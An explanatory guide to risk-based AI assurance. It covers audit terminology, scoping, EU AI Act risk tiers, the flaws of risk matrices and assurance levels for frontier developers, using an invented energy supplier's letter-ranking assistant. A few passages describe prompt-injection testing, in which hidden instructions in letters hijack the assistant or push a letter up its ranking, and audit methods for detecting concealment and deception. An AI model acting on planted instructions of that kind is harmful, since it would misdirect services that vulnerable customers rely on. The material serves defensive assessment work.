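# Risk-based AI assurance: how governance, transparency, security and safety are assessed together

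## What AI assurance is

AI assurance means checking an AI system, and the processes that produced it, against stated criteria and reporting how far the evidence supports the claims made for it. Most people who depend on an AI system cannot inspect it. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool, an insurer pricing a policy, or a customer whose application a program has scored must rely on someone else's claim that the system works. Assurance is meant to give them grounds for trusting that claim.

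The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), separates trust (whether people do rely on a system) from trustworthiness (whether it deserves their reliance). When the two don't match, people either risk harm from a bad system or lose the benefits of a good one. Communicating matters as much as measuring and evaluating, because a company that tests its system thoroughly but keeps the results private gives nobody else a basis for deciding whether to rely on it.

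### Claim, criteria, evidence, conclusion

Assurance has four elements: a claim, the criteria for judging it, evidence, and a conclusion that someone else relies on. Suppose an energy supplier uses an AI assistant to rank customers' hardship letters by urgency. The supplier claims that the assistant ranks urgent letters at the top. That is too vague to check, so the assessor needs a criterion. For example, the assistant must put 95% of the letters that experienced staff judge urgent in the top band. The evidence might be a test on past letters, the system's logs and interviews with the staff who use it. The assessor then concludes in writing that the claim holds, fails, or holds only for some kinds of letter, and the supplier's board or the energy regulator acts on that conclusion.

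Assurance requires criteria, and the choice of criteria can change the verdict. The UK government's guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the accounting profession's international standards, gives the example of customer satisfaction in the framework printed in its 2021 handbook. One assessor might count the complaints that a firm resolved to the customer's satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases over the next three months, and the two could reach different verdicts on the same firm.

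Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. Ten thousand test letters would be enough for the energy supplier, but if its own engineers had made them all up, the letters would be poor evidence of how real customers write.

Assurance also requires that someone else relies on the conclusion. Under the IAASB framework, the party responsible for the thing being examined may be one of the report's users but not the only one. Testing by a developer purely to improve a model is therefore useful but isn't assurance. The other user can be in the same company, as when a supervisory board wants assurance about what the executives have told it.

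### Accounting and safety engineering

The term "assurance" comes from accounting. The IAASB framework lists five elements: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. The three parties are the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it and the intended users. In a financial audit, the subject matter is the company's financial position and the criteria are accounting rules. Managers apply those rules to produce financial statements, and the practitioner gathers evidence on whether the statements contain a material error. Nothing in this structure is specific to finance, and the same framework covers greenhouse gas statements, internal controls and compliance with the law. CDEI applied the five elements to AI almost unchanged.

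Accountants also brought the practice of acknowledging that their conclusions may be wrong. Their standard for work beyond financial accounts is ISAE 3000, which Malaysia's profession adopted as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). It defines "engagement risk" as the chance that a practitioner gives a clean conclusion on faulty information. The practitioner can lower this risk, further for "reasonable" assurance than for "limited" assurance, but cannot remove it.

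Safety engineers arrived at something similar, the safety case, after a series of disasters. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases*, a 2019 paper, traces the idea to the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s, which happened although safety standards were already in force. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction in the UK nuclear industry to 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and Lord Cullen led a public inquiry, as *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recounts. An assurance case has the same form as a safety case but may argue for any property, such as security or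 fairness.

The engineers added an explicit argument to assurance. Accountants can usually refer to shared rules, but the operator of a new kind of reactor often has none to follow. The regulator therefore sets a goal, and the operator must explain, step by step, why the evidence shows that the plant meets it. AI developers mostly lack shared rules too, which helps to explain why *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed this method for the most capable general-purpose models.

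Feakins and colleagues think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" without much of the discipline behind it. They say a proper safety case follows a system from early design to decommissioning, while the AI versions mostly argue, at the point of release, that tests found nothing dangerous. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. A case written at the end risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made. The method's long history is a good reason to try it on AI, but only weak grounds for assuming it will work there. *Safety cases for frontier AI* itself concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are.

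### Evaluation, risk management and certification

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does on a set of tasks or inputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations running them, and reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Under either definition, an evaluation produces a result, such as 91 out of 100 urgent letters ranked correctly. Assurance also includes deciding whether 91 is enough, whether the test letters resembled real ones, and what the supplier may claim based on the result.

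Risk management is the organisation's own continuing effort to limit harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) found five components in most methods for assessing risk or impact: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating them. The result is typically an open-ended list. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) contrasts risk management with an external audit, which has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. Assurance uses risk management to decide where to look, and also examines the risk management itself. If the energy supplier's risk register names "vulnerable customer ranked too low" and lists a daily staff check as the control, the assessor finds out whether staff carry out the check and how many bad rankings they catch.

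Certification is narrower. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines it as an independent body's statement that something meets specified requirements. An organisation's statement about itself is a "declaration", and a statement about a certifier's competence is "accreditation". ISO publishes standards but certifies nobody, according to its *Conformity assessment* web page, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another body. A certificate can cover a product, a process, a person or a whole organisation, and readers often miss the difference. A certificate for the energy supplier's management procedures would not show whether its assistant ranks letters well.

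### Two meanings of "audit"

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from audit in three ways. An audit examines what a system produces, while assurance also examines the processes behind it. Assurance continues throughout the system's life, whereas audits mostly happen after deployment. Assurance also involves working with the people responsible for the system to improve it, while an audit looks for failures to comply and is fairly punitive. By this definition, an audit is one large component of assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole process, and that they chose "assurance" partly because it sounds more voluntary and forward-looking.

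Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" in the wider sense. In their "frontier AI auditing", third parties with deep access to non-public information check developers' claims and evaluate their systems and practices. The audits cover how a company secures its information, uses its models internally and makes safety decisions, and they continue after release. Nearly all of this is assurance, judging by what the audits examine and when, and Brundage and colleagues grade them by "AI Assurance Levels".

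Whether assessors should help improve the systems they assess is a more serious question than which word to use. An assessor who helps a team fix its system will eventually have to judge the results of their own advice, and Brundage and colleagues strongly emphasize keeping auditors free of such ties. Lam and colleagues have a milder worry, that auditors who run the tests themselves lose the distance they need to judge how rigorous the tests were. An assessor can be both constructive and independent, but only with safeguards.

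Older professions use the terms differently from Kim and colleagues. The IAASB counts an audit of financial statements as one kind of assurance engagement, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary allows audits of management systems and processes as well as products. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats auditing as one specialism within a future assurance profession. All these usages involve an examination against set criteria that ends in findings. Readers therefore learn very little from a company's announcement that it has "passed an audit" unless the company also names the criteria, the scope and the auditor.

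### First, second and third parties

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessors by their relation to the thing being assessed. A first party provides it, a second party has an interest in it as a user, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The energy supplier acts as a first party when it tests its own assistant, and as a second party when it tests the developer's language model before buying it. A laboratory with no stake in either company would be a third party.

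A consultant whom the supplier hires and controls does first-party work, even if the report carries the consultant's name. Examples of second parties include regulators who enforce consumer protection law, because they represent users' interests.

AI researchers use these terms more loosely. Kim and colleagues call an assessment third-party if the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include assessors from another department of the same company, which ISO/IEC would class as a first party. Lam and colleagues more strictly require either that the auditor has no contract with the organisation under audit or, if that organisation pays the auditor, that rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest apply.

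### Four domains

Assessors can sort their questions about an AI system into four domains.

| Domain | Question | Asked of the invented energy supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who decides, and do people follow the rules? | Who approved the assistant, and who can switch it off? |
| Transparency | What can people know and trace? | Can staff reconstruct why a letter got its rank? |
| Security | What can an adversary do? | Can a letter with hidden instructions take over the messaging function? |
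| Safety | What harm arises in use or misuse? | Do people in danger of losing their heating wait too long? |

Other schemes divide the field differently. The UK government's five principles for AI group safety with security and treat fairness and the right to contest a decision as separate principles. Under the four questions above, an unfair ranking belongs to safety because it is a harm, while a customer's route of appeal belongs to governance. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk, three of which are mainly safety matters: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, breaches of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

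Security and safety are the hardest areas to separate. If a fraudster hijacks the assistant and sends customers a false payment link, the way the fraudster got in is a security finding and the money customers lose is a safety finding. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically built separate cases for the two, despite efforts to combine them. One reason to keep them separate is that attackers look for ways around a new defence, whereas testing a worn valve doesn't change how it fails.

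A system can pass assessment in one domain and fail in another. Suppose security testers spend two weeks hiding instructions in letters to the invented assistant and trying to extract other customers' data, and they fail every time. Then a woman whose husband depends on an oxygen machine at home writes two polite lines asking for more time to pay. The assistant ranks her letter near the bottom because its scores track distressed wording more closely than medical need. No attack was involved, the decision is fully traceable because the log records the letter, score and model version, and staff followed the approved procedure of reading the top two hundred letters each day. An assessor who checked only security, record-keeping and compliance with procedure would have found nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, judging the whole system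 from only one part of the assessment.

In a full assessment, the assessor first defines the scope, which covers the system and version, its uses, and the risks that deserve the closest attention. The assessor and the people who will rely on the result then choose a level of assurance, meaning how confident the conclusion has to be, which determines how much evidence and access the work requires. The assessor examines the four domains and combines the findings, since a weakness in one can undo a strength in another. For example, if an intruder can alter the logs, any safety result drawn from them is in doubt. Someone with the authority then decides whether the system may run, may run under conditions, or must stay off. The assessor reports the conclusion, with its scope and reservations, to those who rely on it. Rechecks follow on a schedule and after any major change, because models, surrounding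 software and users' habits all shift. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

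## Risk-based scoping: what is assessed and how thoroughly

Before any testing, the assessor scopes the work by deciding what to examine and how thoroughly. Scoping has six steps: list the AI systems in use, describe each one's purpose and the people it affects, define the boundary of what will be assessed, rate its inherent risk (the risk before accounting for controls), assign a risk tier, and plan the assessment to match that tier. Most organisations use more AI systems than they could examine closely, so the amount of work has to depend on the harm each system could do. Errors in scoping are hard to notice later, because a system missing from the list won't be tested.

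### Listing the systems and their uses

An energy supplier that knows about the AI assistant it built may still not know about an AI feature that a vendor switched on in the last update to its call-centre software. The Australian Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* offers three practical triggers that avoid long arguments over what counts as AI. Staff should consider assurance when the project team identifies that it uses AI, when a vendor describes its product as using AI, or when users, the public or other stakeholders believe that AI is in use. The last trigger will include some ordinary software. That seems acceptable, since ruling out a spreadsheet takes minutes, and an organisation whose customers think a machine is rejecting them owes them an answer anyway.

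Each entry on the list should then describe what the system is for, what data it receives, what it can do without a person's approval, who uses it and who bears the consequences. The purpose of a general-purpose model is hard to pin down because people use it for things nobody planned. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude models from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. An inventory that described Claude as a writing and coding tool would leave out this use, in which a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. Where an organisation may lawfully read its usage logs, they are better evidence of purpose than the product description.

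The invented energy supplier provides an example of a useful description. It receives about 500 hardship letters each working day, or 125,000 a year. A language model, accessed through an outside developer's API, reads each letter, and the supplier's own software turns the output into an urgency score. Staff read the 200 highest-scoring letters the same day. The assistant sends the other customers a message offering a standard payment plan, and staff read their letters only if they reply. A separate billing system schedules disconnections for unpaid accounts unless staff place a hold.

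Staff use the assistant, but its errors would harm customers. In the most severe case, a household that depends on medical equipment writes for help, the assistant ranks the letter low, nobody places a hold, and the household loses power.

### Model, system or organisation

The assessor can draw the boundary around the model, the system or the whole organisation. A model is the trained network on its own. Testing it is comparatively cheap and repeatable, and a developer can test it once for all its customers. For the energy supplier, a model test might show how well the language model recognises urgency in letters generally, but not whether urgent letters reach the top two hundred, because that depends on the supplier's instructions to the model, its scoring software and the number of letters that arrive that day.

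A system includes all of those, along with filters, data sources, tools and the people who act on the output. An assessment of the organisation also covers who chose the cut-off of two hundred, what evidence they had, and whether another department uses the same model with fewer restrictions.

Brundage and colleagues argue that for frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, the company as a whole is the most important level to assess. They want lead auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. They include hardware partly because a company that cannot account for its computing power may be running training or internal deployments that the auditors know nothing about. Examining governance also helps auditors judge how far to trust a document, because it shows them who wrote it and under what incentives. But in their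 survey of the field as of December 2025, they found that third-party assessments concentrated on technical systems, often just models, and comparatively rarely examined organisational practices.

Their recommendation suits a company that trains its own models in its own data centres. It is harder to apply to the energy supplier, which has no power to inspect the developer's hardware or interview its staff. A workable rule for a deployer is to start from the severe case and include whatever could cause or stop it. The billing system carries out the disconnection, so it is in scope even though it contains no AI. The developer's training process is out of scope, and the assessor treats the developer's statements about it as claims that need support. The scope document should state both decisions so that readers can see what the conclusion doesn't cover.

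### Four abstraction errors

Scoping an assessment too narrowly can lead assessors to judge the whole from one part, which is called an abstraction error. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, and add that auditors easily drift towards what is simplest to understand instead of what is riskiest.

"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the others. Developers keep many versions of their models, including research models, previews for partners, variants tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly find that the flagship model is well controlled while a riskier version runs elsewhere. The energy supplier's assessor could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by studying only the hardship assistant while the debt-collection team uses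 the same language model to write final demands.

"Configuration drift" occurs when the setup in use differs from the one that was tested, either from the start or after later changes. Somebody can change the model's instructions, relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Each change can alter what the system does, even if the original model stays the same.

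A dispute from the 2026 US midterm elections shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a difference matters. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers asked common questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

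Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Programs use that interface to query the model without the app that ordinary users see. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface. Both statements could be true if the safeguards were off for part of the test but made little difference when they were on. Putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates would settle it.

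It is legitimate to test the developer interface, since other companies build products on it. The energy supplier is one of them, so it cannot assume that protections in the developer's consumer app cover its own assistant. For every test, an assessor should record the interface, date, model version, instructions and connected tools. At least some tests should access the system the way real users do.

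The third kind of error is to assume that safe components make a safe system. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model may refuse harmful requests in an isolated chat but still help to cause harm when other software chains many of its actions together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. In the invented case, suppose the ranking passes its accuracy test and the messages pass a review for tone and content. A customer with a medical emergency could still receive a friendly message about payment plans, assume that somebody has read her letter, and not phone. Neither test would find this problem, because it arises only when a customer whose letter was misranked also receives a reassuring message.

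Finally, an assessor can draw the security boundary in the wrong place. A developer may protect its public interface well but leave its training infrastructure or stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards on the public interface. At least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. The energy supplier has no weights to lose, but the letters it receives contain medical details. Testers could spend two weeks attacking the web form that receives them and never check the shared drive where contractors can read them all.

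Brundage and colleagues argue from these errors that assessing the whole company is the best way to reach confident conclusions, even if it is hard to achieve in practice. A narrower assessment is still sound if its conclusion is equally narrow, but it becomes misleading when a company advertises a finding about one product as a finding about itself. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and allow audits of particular components if the auditors frame the conclusions in relation to the larger company.

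### Finding risks that a checklist misses

A project team has to identify risks before it can rate them. Teams tend to list failures they have already met, and standard checklists add only those already known to others. To help teams find more risks, MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, developed a "risk discovery protocol". Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) describe the accompanying map of assurance needs in *The AI Assurance Landscape*. To make it, they identified about 50 assurance documents, separated ideas that other authors had lumped together, and merged different names for the same idea. The map contains 66 specific needs in 11 categories. People with a stake in a system use it to explore which needs might go unmet, since each unmet need is a possible risk.

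For the hardship assistant, the need "accessible" might lead a team to ask about letters in other languages or letters dictated by a carer. The language risk is realistic, since in the voting test 32% of answers to Spanish questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The need "supports redress and feedback" might lead the team to ask how a customer would learn that a program had ranked her letter low. A team that thought only about accuracy and data protection could miss both questions.

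The map is only a list of 66 needs, which MITRE's team drew from documents available in early to mid 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. Ward and colleagues present it as a supplement to an organisation's own framework. The map's value depends on who goes through it. Engineers working alone will probably find mostly engineering problems, so the supplier should invite the staff who read the letters and a charity that advises people in debt.

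Records of past incidents offer another check. Brundage and colleagues compared their four risk categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every entry except those that didn't involve a frontier AI system, such as incidents with self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm. This is reassuring, but incident reports cover only harms that somebody noticed and connected to AI. For example, if a household lost its power after a low ranking, the supplier's records would probably show an ordinary disconnection.

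They also leave out slow changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise. That is reasonable for auditing developers, but the supplier should include these changes. If its staff read only the letters the assistant selects, within a few years they may no longer recognise an urgent letter near the bottom of the pile, which would make the human check much less useful.

### Rating by legal category

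Assessors rate inherent risk mainly by legal category, by score or by expert judgement. The EU's AI Act is the leading example of legal categories. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, describes four levels of risk, which depend mostly on what people use a system for. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the one behind the hardship assistant. These rules depend on a model's capabilities and have applied to developers since August 2025.

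The EU changed several of the dates in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes these changes.

| Class | Examples | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (banned) | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Unacceptable, added in 2026 | Apps that generate non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
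| High, by listed use (Annex III) | CV-sorting; credit scoring; safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High, through a regulated product (Annex I) | AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited (transparency duties) | Chatbots; synthetic images and text | 2 August 2026, with some existing generators given until 2 December 2026 |
| Minimal or none | Most other systems | No specific duties |

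The high-risk rules were due earlier, but the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real. She thinks the law still demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

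Legal categories make assessments more consistent. Two assessors looking at a CV-sorting program should reach the same answer, and the company cannot persuade them to change it. But the categories are coarse and can miss a dangerous system such as the hardship assistant. Even if the supplier operates in the EU, the assistant may not count as high-risk. It helps to decide who keeps their electricity, which sounds like the "essential services" on the high-risk list, but the list includes only certain uses of that kind, and the assistant ranks letters without deciding anyone's entitlement.

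It is also unlikely to count as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, narrows that term to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a supplier that describes its assistant as a faster way to handle the post makes it less likely that the assistant will be classed as high-risk.

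Another gap is that systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private company could launch a high-risk system in 2026, make no significant changes to its design, and never face those rules. The legal class therefore works well as a minimum. An assessor should treat a system in a high class as high-risk at once, regardless of when the rules begin to apply, but a low class is weak evidence that the system is harmless.

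### Rating by score and by judgement

Scoring systems use a fixed set of questions and convert the answers into a number or band. The Australian state of New South Wales recently redesigned its scheme for government AI with the help of CSIRO, the national science agency. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* explains the main idea, which is to separate intrinsic risk from design risk. Intrinsic risk comes with the task, whether an AI system, ordinary software or a person does it. It has three dimensions: the purpose and domain, how irreversible the harm would be, and who is affected and how vulnerable they are.

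Design risk comes from choices about how to build and run the system. It has seven dimensions:

- autonomy and human override
- how sensitive the data is
- whether people can get errors corrected
- how mature the system is
- control and transparency
- security and operating context
- how directly the output leads to a decision

Separating the risk of the task from the risk of the design helps because different people can assess each one. People who know the domain can consider whether to use AI for the task at all, and engineers can work on making the design safer. For example, deciding which hardship letters to read first is risky even when people do it by hand, and no software design will change that. Sending automatic messages to everyone below the cut-off is a design choice that the supplier could quickly reverse.

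Intrinsic risk differs slightly from inherent risk. The hardship assistant can send messages on its own, which adds to the risk before any controls are considered, so this ability belongs in the inherent rating, although CSIRO would class it as design. A staff member's power to stop a message is a control, so the assessor should leave it out of the inherent rating. Otherwise a team could lower its tier by promising a safeguard, and so avoid the assessment that would have checked whether the safeguard works. CSIRO's designers similarly avoided questions of the form "Have you used X safeguard?" and asked about the underlying conditions instead.

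The New South Wales tool passes each case through four layers. One identifies intrinsic risks and classes tasks that involve health, safety, fundamental rights or irreversible harm as high-risk by default. A pattern-matching layer checks for dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data without any means of redress. A safety-net layer checks for high risks that the others may have missed, and a scoring layer adds everything up and compares the total with the earlier results. CSIRO justifies using several layers on the grounds that fixed rules are consistent but can miss context, and that badly set thresholds make scores unreliable. Disagreement between layers marks a case that needs a closer look. The hardship assistant, for example, might get a moderate total because of its detailed logs and mature software but still be high-risk on the intrinsic layer.

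CSIRO tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases and reports that it consistently picked out the high-risk ones. This is encouraging, but the set included only 20 reference cases with known risk levels, CSIRO had helped to build the tool, and its account gives no rate of missed cases.

Expert judgement is the best method for unfamiliar systems. A debt adviser might tell the energy supplier that some of the sickest customers write the shortest letters, which no standard questionnaire would cover. But experts are scarce, and they disagree. In New South Wales, the earlier scheme brought them in too early or too often, and assessments that relied on their interpretation sometimes gave different results for similar cases. It makes sense to save experts for cases where the law and the score lead to different ratings, or where the system is new. When the methods conflict, the highest rating should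 stand unless someone with authority writes down why it is wrong.

### The risk matrix

The most familiar scoring method uses a matrix to multiply likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 5. New South Wales moved away from this method in its redesign, and simple arithmetic shows what is wrong with it.

The numbers on such scales are usually labels for words like "rare" and "catastrophic". Suppose each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase, which is plausible when severity runs from a minor annoyance to a death. Expected harm (probability times the size of the harm) is then proportional to 10 raised to the power of the likelihood score plus the severity score. The scores should therefore be added, but the matrix multiplies them. The table takes the expected harm in the lowest cell, 1×1, as one unit.

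| Likelihood × severity | Matrix score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 100 |
| 1×5 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 5×1 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 3×2 | 6 | 1,000 |
| 3×3 | 9 | 10,000 |

A 1×5 risk scores one point more than a 2×2 risk but carries a hundred times the expected harm. Risks of 5×1 and 3×3 carry the same expected harm but score 5 and 9. Worse, a 3×2 risk ranks above a 1×5 risk despite carrying a tenth of its expected harm.

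The hardship assistant has this problem. If the team rates "message quotes the wrong payment date" as 3×2 and "household on medical equipment loses power" as 1×5, the wrong date ranks as the bigger problem, with a score of 6 against 5.

Even the likelihood rating of 1 is doubtful, because it depends on whether likelihood is measured per letter or per year. If one letter in a thousand comes from a household that depends on medical equipment, and the assistant ranks 4% of those letters too low, it makes five dangerous rankings a year out of 125,000 letters. That is one in 25,000 letters, which the team might well call rare, giving a score of 5. But at least one such ranking is practically certain in any year, which would give a score of 25.

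The matrix is still defensible for triage, the quick first sorting of many cases. A company with two hundred AI systems cannot build a statistical model for each, and a matrix at least makes people think about likelihood and severity separately. It also orders risks better than the examples above suggest. Under the same tenfold assumption, a five-by-five matrix has 300 possible pairs of cells, and multiplication puts only four of them in the wrong order and ties two more that should differ. All six mistakes involve a cell that combines the lowest score on one scale with one of the two highest on the other, as the cell for a rare catastrophe does.

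The team can fix this by keeping the matrix for sorting, stating the unit of likelihood, and adding a rule that any credible path to death or irreversible harm puts a system in the high tier whatever its score. A path should count as credible only if someone can describe it step by step, because otherwise the rule would cover even trivial systems. For the hardship assistant, the steps are a low ranking, an automatic message, no hold, and a disconnection.

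Another reason to give rare, severe harms more attention than their expected value suggests is that only deliberate testing is likely to reveal the weakness behind them in time. Frequent small harms produce complaints, and the supplier will hear about wrong payment dates within a week, but a catastrophe that happens once in several years gives no such warning.

### From a tier to a plan

The tier fixes the domains, the tests, the assessor's independence and the frequency of rechecks. The invented supplier might use three tiers.

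| Tier | Example | Domains | Tests | Assessor | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Summarises internal meetings | Security and data handling | Review of settings and access | The team that runs it | Every two years |
| Medium | Answers tariff questions online | All four, in outline | Sample of real questions; basic attacks | Another department | Yearly |
| High | Ranks hardship letters | All four, in depth | Past letters; hidden instructions; interviews; trial of the whole process | Outside body | Every six months |

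A major change should trigger a recheck in any tier. Another company could reasonably choose different details, although the law sometimes dictates who must do the assessment. The tier also differs from the assurance level. A high tier usually calls for high confidence, but a board might want near certainty about one narrow claim concerning a low-risk system.

Legal duties can supply part of the assessment plan. Taylor Wessing's *Implementation of an AI governance framework*, a law firm's guide to the AI Act, lists obligations for high-risk systems that can each become a check, such as risk management, technical documentation, automatic recording of events, human oversight and monitoring after release. It also lists lighter obligations for deployers than for the companies that supply the systems. A plan based only on a deployer's legal duties could therefore check too little where customers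 interact with the system.

The hardship assistant is in the high tier because of the household on medical equipment, and it needs all four assessments for the same reason. The governance assessor asks who set the cut-off at two hundred letters and who can suspend disconnections when the ranking fails. The transparency assessor checks whether customers learn that a program sorted their letters. Security testers try to move a letter up the list with hidden instructions, since each letter that reaches the top two hundred this way displaces another. The safety assessor measures how often letters from people in danger fall below the cut-off, and what happens to them next.

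The plan should put the most effort where the severe case is most likely to arise. Households on medical equipment send about 125 letters a year, so a random sample of a thousand past letters would contain one such letter on average. The assessor would learn almost nothing from that sample about the risk that put the system in the high tier. The plan therefore has to include a separate collection of these letters, including short and polite ones, and staff will need to search several years of records to find them.

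A system wrongly placed in the low tier will probably stay there, because low-tier systems get little scrutiny. The supplier can guard against this by choosing a few low-tier systems at random each year and assessing them as if they were high-risk. If such an assessment shows that the meeting summariser is sending notes about named customers to an outside company, the supplier has found a fault in both the summariser and the questions used to place it in the low tier.

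## Levels of assurance and the access they require

A risk tier describes how much harm a system could do, while an assurance level describes how sure the assessor is of a conclusion about the system. People often confuse the two. Suppose an energy supplier's assistant ranks 4% of letters from households on medical equipment too low. An assessor who tests it on 20 such letters has a 44% chance of seeing no errors (0.96^20 ≈ 0.44). With 125 letters, that chance falls below 1%. The assistant is equally dangerous in both cases, but finding no errors in 125 letters would justify much more confidence than finding none in 20.

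A high level of assurance therefore does not imply a favorable conclusion. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor. When a company advertises a "high-assurance audit", the term describes how thorough the audit was, so readers still need to find out what it concluded.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants offer two levels. For reasonable assurance, the level of a yearly financial audit, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that don't fit, and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The wording of the conclusion differs too. For the energy supplier, the two versions might read:

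- **Reasonable:** "In our opinion, the assistant met the supplier's ranking criterion, in all material respects, from January to June."
- **Limited:** "Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the assistant failed to meet the supplier's ranking criterion, in all material respects, from January to June."

"Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. Readers can easily mistake a limited assurance conclusion for confirmation that nothing material is wrong. An assessor who had done almost nothing could truthfully write one, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know what the assessor did. The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the procedures and to warn that they were less extensive than those for reasonable assurance.

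Even reasonable assurance can be wrong, because practitioners examine samples, rely on judgement and can miss a well-made forgery.

### Four levels for frontier AI developers

Brundage and colleagues extended this idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI developers. Each level includes all the access available at the levels below it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
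|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Several model versions through an API; filters that auditors can switch off | Partial access to internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use | Full access to all models; training data; computing records with cryptographic proof | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure |
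| Access to the organisation | Written statements; organisation chart; key staff | Safety cases; decision records; past incidents; staff across departments | Any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Full access for several independent teams; short-notice site inspections |
| Methods | Private tests; brief red-teaming; document review | Repeating some of the company's evaluations; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Constant monitoring; research on model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the audit's own tools |
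| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas not sampled | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Completely new methods of evasion |
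| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable, with pilots already done | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

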